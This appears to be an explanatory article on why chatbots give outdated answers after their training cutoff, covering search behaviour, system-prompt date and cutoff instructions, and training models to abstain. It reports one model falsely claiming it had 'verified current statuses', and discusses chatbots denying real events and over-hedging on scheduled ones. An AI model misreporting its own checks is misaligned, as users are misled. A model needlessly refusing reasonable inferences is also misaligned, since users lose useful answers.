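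Some models searched the web but put an old year in the query. Ed Iskenderian, a builder of racing engines, died on 4 February 2026. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched for his name with "alive 2025", found reports of his 104th birthday and recommended him. It wrote that it had "verified current statuses". Its other four queries also contained 2025, although the prompt gave a date in 2026. Similarly, OLMo 2 had repeated the year in its prompt but kept using verb tenses that suited an earlier year. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but a wrong assumption about the year can evidently cause errors in a model's searches as well as its answers.

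The failure rates apply to requests that were unusually likely to mislead the chatbots. Only 9% of the candidate requests about deaths passed the selection for Claude Opus 4.7, and 30% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so ordinary requests for recommendations should go wrong less often. Because everyone in this part of the test had died, it doesn't measure how often chatbots report that a living person has died.

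### How a product decides whether to search

According to the Tow Center's article in Columbia Journalism Review, the systems that decide when to search rely on a prompt's wording and context. Words like "latest" or "today" make a search more likely, whereas asking who could write a foreword reads like a question about the history of computing.

Even when the need for a search is clearer, models sometimes skip it. Walters and colleagues cite work by Sahil Kale, who found that four models failed to search on 6.1% to 12.5% of the questions that required it.

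Searching every time can do harm. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that search for answers that no page could provide. Irrelevant results can then lead a model to attempt a question it would otherwise have correctly declined to answer.

Checking every fact behind an answer is harder still. A model that lists speakers is assuming that each of them is alive, and it has to notice this unstated assumption before it can check it. Phukan and colleagues suggest that a model should weigh both how likely an assumption is to be out of date and how much the answer depends on it. They think models check who holds an office more readily than whether someone is alive because offices change hands routinely, while any one person's death is rare.

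The risk of recommending someone who has died grows with the length of the list. If a model recommends five people in their nineties, and each has an independent 10% chance of having died since the training data ended, the chance that all five are alive is 0.9⁵, or 59%. That leaves a 41% chance that at least one has died, so five quick searches would be worthwhile. For five people in their thirties, with a chance of perhaps 0.1% each, the total risk would be only about 0.5%, and a model could reasonably skip the searches.

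More reasoning effort helps mainly because models then search more. Between the low and high settings, the share of requests about deaths that failed because the model ran no relevant search fell by an average of 28.9 percentage points, while accuracy rose by an average of 28.1 points. On a common set of these requests, GPT-5.4 ran no search for 58.5% at low effort but only 2.5% at high effort.

### Why high scores and viral failures can both be genuine

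Even a 5% error rate would be enough for users to keep posting screenshots of wrong answers, but the errors are not spread evenly. The news tests gave the date, named the event and asked for a detail that only a recent article could supply. A chatbot given all those cues will usually search, which usually leads to a good answer.

When chatbots with web search still give outdated answers, the reason is often that the model does not recognise that a fact may have changed. A question about a country's president may not prompt a search, because the training data already include a confident answer. ChatGPT's denial that Maduro had been captured, probably made without searching, fits this pattern. This also explains how a chatbot can give the date of a minor event from this morning and still get the name of a head of government wrong.

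Some errors happen even when the model has the new information. In one test by Phukan and colleagues, Qwen3.7-Max was looking for European heads of government who had trained as lawyers. Its search returned a Wikipedia sentence saying Viktor Orbán was prime minister of Hungary "from 2010 to 2026". The model still listed him and gave his current status as "Prime Minister since 2010".

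## What developers have changed, and how well it works

Most remedies that AI companies describe publicly are written instructions, which they can change without retraining a model. Some correct the date, and others cover how the model should handle news it can't confirm. Researchers have also tried training models to behave correctly, with large improvements on a narrow test.

### A line giving the date

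A date line in the system prompt gives the model the current date, but no information about what has happened since its training data ended. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Haiku 3* (2024) includes "The current date is" near the top, followed by a slot that software fills in. Anthropic kept a separate line like this in its 2025 prompts.

By 2026 the date had moved within Claude's system prompt. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, observes that the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 contains the date only once, a few lines from the end, and that this suits caching. A provider can store the computation for the start of a prompt and reuse it in other conversations, but only up to the first word that differs. If the date were near the top, the provider could not reuse most of the stored computation once the date changed.

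A line giving the date works well for the question "What year is it?" but less well for questions that depend on the answer. In the experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues, it usually changed the year a model stated but rarely changed the year its verb tenses implied. Gemini 3 treated Alice Blair's newsletter as fiction even though it had the correct date.

Google's suggested wording for Gemini 3 Flash tells the model to use the supplied date when it writes search queries. This addresses the mistake DeepSeek V4 Pro made when it put "2025" in its searches in 2026. But the suggestion ends, "Remember it is 2025 this year." If a developer pasted that sentence into a product and didn't update it, the product would have had the wrong year from 1 January 2026. Having software insert the current year avoids this problem.

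In *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*, some developers object to any automatic date because it interferes with tests that must run as though on a fixed day. One participant concludes that OpenAI is catering to people who complain that a chatbot doesn't know the date. Those people far outnumber the testers, so a date is a sensible default, but developers have a good case for being able to replace it.

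### A stated cutoff and instructions for later news

Anthropic's prompts have stated the model's cutoff since at least 2024. The instructions about what to do with later news have changed more.

| Prompt | Stated cutoff | Instruction about later events |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2024 | August 2023 | Answer as "a highly informed individual from August 2023" would |
| Anthropic, 2025 (Claude Opus 4) | January 2025 | The model "can't know either way" and "neither agrees with nor denies" claims |
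| Anthropic, November 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) | May 2025 | The model "often can't know either way" and recommends turning on search |
| Anthropic, November 2026 (Claude Opus 5) | May 2026 | The model "neither confirms nor denies" claims it can't verify without search |

The 2024 version left the model to work out how a person from August 2023 would respond to news from the future. The 2025 version ruled out both falsely denying and falsely asserting events, but its phrase "can't know either way" was too strong. A model can be almost certain that an eclipse happened if it was predicted for the month after the model's cutoff, and it can estimate whether a film with a release date is out. Adding "often" allowed for such inferences.

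Anthropic went further in a September 2026 prompt for a model with a June 2026 cutoff, writing that if the model has no real basis for a name, figure or other fact, it "says it doesn't know rather than guessing". The November prompt for Claude Opus 5 lacks this sentence.

Anthropic has also changed its advice about disagreements. In 2025 it told the model to think carefully before accepting a correction, "since users sometimes make errors themselves". That is a reasonable guard against sycophancy, but in an argument about the year the user is nearly always right. In the prompt for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic leaves out that sentence and tells the model to own its mistakes and fix them without excessive apology.

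The facts that Anthropic adds by hand are temporary. Willison notes that the prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 no longer includes the sentence stating that Donald Trump was president, because the model's January 2026 cutoff made it unnecessary. The notice about the suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 could also go out of date, so Anthropic tells the model to look for newer information when it can search.

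It's hard to tell how well these instructions work. When Paleka and colleagues changed the cutoff in GPT-4o's prompt by a month, the model gave a correct answer instead of a false denial, but that was only one question. Claude did not deny Maduro's capture on the morning it happened, but it may have searched the web. Anthropic's prompt pages don't compare how often a model denies real events with and without these instructions, although the company could easily test this. Anthropic also says the published text is only one version, used in some chats with web search off.

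The wording of an instruction probably affects how well it works. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, told models to answer as if from an earlier date and checked whether the answers included later facts. Fewer later facts appeared after "Use only information available before May 1, 2009" than after "Assume today is May 1, 2009", although both set the same limit. Instructions also worked better when placed before the question than after it.

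Anthropic asks the chatbot to answer as a well-informed person from May 2026 would. This resembles the weaker wording, though explicit rules follow it. Moving the date to the end of the system prompt should do less harm, because the date still comes before the user's question.

### What Google and OpenAI tell developers and users

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro, ten months before the model's release. Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the supplied text contradicts facts about the real world, for example when a prompt describes crabs as fictional. True news from November 2025 can conflict with the training data in the same way, because the data end in January.

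Google's solution is for developers to tell the model to rely only on the supplied text, not on its own knowledge. This could have stopped Gemini 3 from rejecting Andrej Karpathy's articles, but the model would probably also accept forged ones. The instruction therefore suits a product that answers questions about a company's own documents better than it suits a general chatbot, whose users can paste in anything.

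OpenAI's main rules on the subject are general. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the May 2024 first version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, listed "Express uncertainty" and "Use the right tool for the job" as default behaviours. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules of the February 2025 version, where expressing uncertainty is a guideline, the level that context overrides most easily. The rule against sycophancy is one level higher. A user who asks for short, blunt answers might therefore get a date without being told that it is uncertain.

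OpenAI tells users on its help page that a model "may express high confidence even in incorrect answers" and advises them to check whether the search icon is on or the reply cites web sources. This is good advice, but people are most likely to follow it when they already suspect an error.

### Rules for when to search

Search can supply the missing events, but only if the model uses it, and the instructions on when to search are mostly unpublished. Willison got a reply from Claude Fable 5.1 describing separate blocks, after its core prompt, for features such as web search. A model's account of its own prompt isn't fully reliable, but this one fits Anthropic's statement that chats with search use other versions of the prompt. In *Claude Opus 4.7*, elvec1o's unofficial comparison lists a new section called "search_first" at the top of that model's behaviour rules in April 2026.

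Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) includes a related rule about tools in general. The model sees only part of its tool list and must search the full list before claiming that it can't do something. If someone asks whether their team won last night, the model may have to find out which team they support and then find a tool for the score. The rule mainly prevents needless claims of ignorance, but it would also suit a request like the TikTok creator Husk's, since a model that looked for a timer and found none would have grounds for saying it doesn't have one.

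Telling a model to search isn't enough by itself. The models that Phukan and colleagues tested were told to search and still often failed to check whether a person was alive.

### Training a model to abstain

Training can change what a model does when no instruction fits the question. Kalai and colleagues' confidence threshold could be used to reward models in training as well as to score tests, but there is little direct evidence on whether that would reduce errors about dates. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate of guessing shows that a leading model can decline most questions it can't answer, but not which part of its training was responsible.

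The closest experiment is by Ding and colleagues, who trained models with example answers instead of rewards. One of their questions asked when rescuers freed twelve boys and their football coach from a flooded cave in Thailand. The prompt allowed only information from before 10 June 2018, and the rescue was on 10 July, so the right reply was "I don't know". Without extra training, two Qwen2.5 models still gave the actual later date for about 77% and 70% of such questions.

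Ding and colleagues first trained each model to imitate acceptable answers written by GPT-5.4. This reduced the rates to 35.5% for the smaller model and 20.8% for the larger. They argue that models learn the wrong thing from imitation, because whether an answer is acceptable depends on the cutoff. For example, "10 July 2018" is a mistake under a June cutoff but correct under an August one.

### Training on the difference between plans and events

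The researchers instead trained the Qwen models to criticise answers. The training examples came from GPT-5.4, which received a question, a cutoff and a proposed answer, and wrote a short critique ending in a verdict of right or wrong. In the final test, the Qwen models answered the questions without writing a critique first.

The instructions to GPT-5.4 distinguished scheduled events from completed ones. One example was a request for facts about the 2020 Summer Olympics as of 1 January 2020. According to the critique, it was acceptable to say that the opening ceremony "was planned for July 24, 2020", but not that the torch relay "began on March 26, 2020", because in January the relay was only a plan. The statement about the relay also turned out to be false, because organisers postponed the Games two days before the relay was due to start.

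The next table compares this training with other methods. The date columns show how often a model gave the correct date of an event that came after its imposed cutoff. The list columns show the share of facts from after the cutoff when the model wrote about a topic. Lower is better in all four columns.

| Method | Dates, 7 billion weights | Dates, 14 billion weights | Lists, 7 billion weights | Lists, 14 billion weights |
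|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only | 76.8% | 69.8% | 21.8% | 23.3% |
| Worked examples in the prompt | 21.8% | 19.2% | 26.8% | 30.9% |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 29.5% | 15.2% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Training on acceptable answers | 35.5% | 20.8% | 20.8% | 16.3% |
| Training on critiques | 0.8% | 5.8% | 14.0% | 11.8% |

Three much stronger commercial models without this training gave the later date 20.5% to 42% of the time. Critique training also raised the lists' accuracy by four to five percentage points, so the models were not just writing less informative lists. When the critiques checked facts but ignored the cutoff, the smaller model's rate for lists stayed at 22%, which means the improvement came from the judgements about time.

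The results for dates are less conclusive than they look. Only the correct date counted as a failure, so a model that invented a wrong date would have scored as well as one that said "I don't know". The test also covered only events after the cutoff, so a model that had learned to say "I don't know" to every question would have had a 0% failure rate. Ding and colleagues did not measure how often the trained models declined questions they should have answered.

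The test also differs from a chatbot's usual problem. The models had to leave out later facts that were in their training data, whereas a chatbot asked about last month's news usually lacks the facts. In prompts such as "Assume today is May 1, 2009", the cutoff and the current date are also the same day, while a chatbot's cutoff may be a year in the past. Critique training could teach a chatbot to say that a film "was due to open in December", so that it doesn't falsely assert that the film opened. But the chatbot must also account for December having passed to avoid wrongly denying that the film is out.

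### The costs of caution

All these remedies can make a chatbot more tiresome to use. If three questions in a hundred are about recent events and the chatbot warns about its cutoff every time, 97 of the warnings are useless, and users may learn to skip the other three. Anthropic tells Claude Opus 5 to keep caveats brief and to mention the cutoff only when it is relevant. Still, a warning takes only a few seconds to read and could save a user an hour's drive to a bridge that hasn't opened. A specific warning, such as "my information ends before the planned opening", is more useful than a general reminder that AI can make mistakes.

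Searching more often makes answers slower and more expensive. The delay and expense are hard to justify for a question about the boiling point of water, but worthwhile for the name of a minister, where a few seconds of searching can prevent an error the user has no reason to suspect.

Gullibility is the hardest side effect to avoid. Suppose a user writes that their bank failed this morning and asks what to do. A chatbot that always believed users could help someone spread a rumour by drafting a warning to the bank's customers, while one that always distrusted them might tell a customer of a failed bank that it was fine. A chatbot following the rule of neither confirming nor denying the claim could explain what deposit insurance covers if a bank fails and suggest checking with the regulator.

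But this rule treats likely and unlikely claims alike. An election that was due last week has almost certainly taken place, and a chatbot that refuses to say so is underconfident. The rule is a good minimum for surprising news, but for scheduled events a model should also estimate how likely they are to have happened.

### Four answers to the *Avatar* question

The question that Bing got wrong illustrates such estimates. Suppose that a model's knowledge ends in 2021, when the film was scheduled for release on 16 December 2022, and that 90% of films scheduled a year ahead come out on the planned date. The developer expects use of the model to be spread evenly from September 2022 through August 2023. A user in Blackpool asks on 12 February 2023 where the film is showing.

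| What the chatbot has | Chance that the film is out | Suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| No date and no search | 64% | "It was due in cinemas on 16 December 2022. I don't know today's date, but if that day has passed, it is probably out." |
| The date only | 90% | "It was due on 16 December, about eight weeks ago, so it is very probably out. I can't look up showings, but a local cinema's website will list them." |
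| The date and search | Almost 100% | "It opened on 16 December, and the cinema's website lists showings in Blackpool today at 2.30 and 7.00." |
| The date only, after a wrong denial and the user's objection | Over 99% | "You're right, and I was wrong. The release date passed eight weeks ago, so I should have said that it was probably out." |

If the chatbot doesn't know the current date, it has to allow for two uncertainties. About 71% of the model's expected period of use falls on or after the release date, and 71% × 90% gives 64%. The reply doesn't need to mention that number. If it gives the release date and the condition, the user, who knows what day it is, can immediately settle the larger uncertainty, which is whether the release date has passed.

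Once the chatbot has the date, it can be wrong about whether the film is out only if the release was postponed. Under these assumptions, one film in ten misses its release date, so "It is out" would overstate what the chatbot knows. "I can't confirm whether the film is out" would follow the rule about unverified news but leave out most of what the chatbot can infer.

If a chatbot's search finds a current cinema listing (the times in the table are invented), there is almost no doubt about the answer, so hedging is unnecessary. But the chatbot should be confident because of the listing, not just because it searched. If it found only articles from 2022 that described the film as forthcoming, the second reply would still be the right one.

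In the last case, the chatbot has repeated Bing's error, and the user objects that the film is already out. Before the objection, the chatbot's own information supported a 90% chance that the film was out, or odds of 9 to 1. If the user is 50 times more likely to object when the film is out, the odds rise to 450 to 1, so the chatbot should concede at once. The reply mentions the release date because it is better evidence of the error than the user's insistence. If the user had instead objected that the film came out in 2020, the chatbot should have kept to its answer, because its training data from 2021 still described the film as unreleased.
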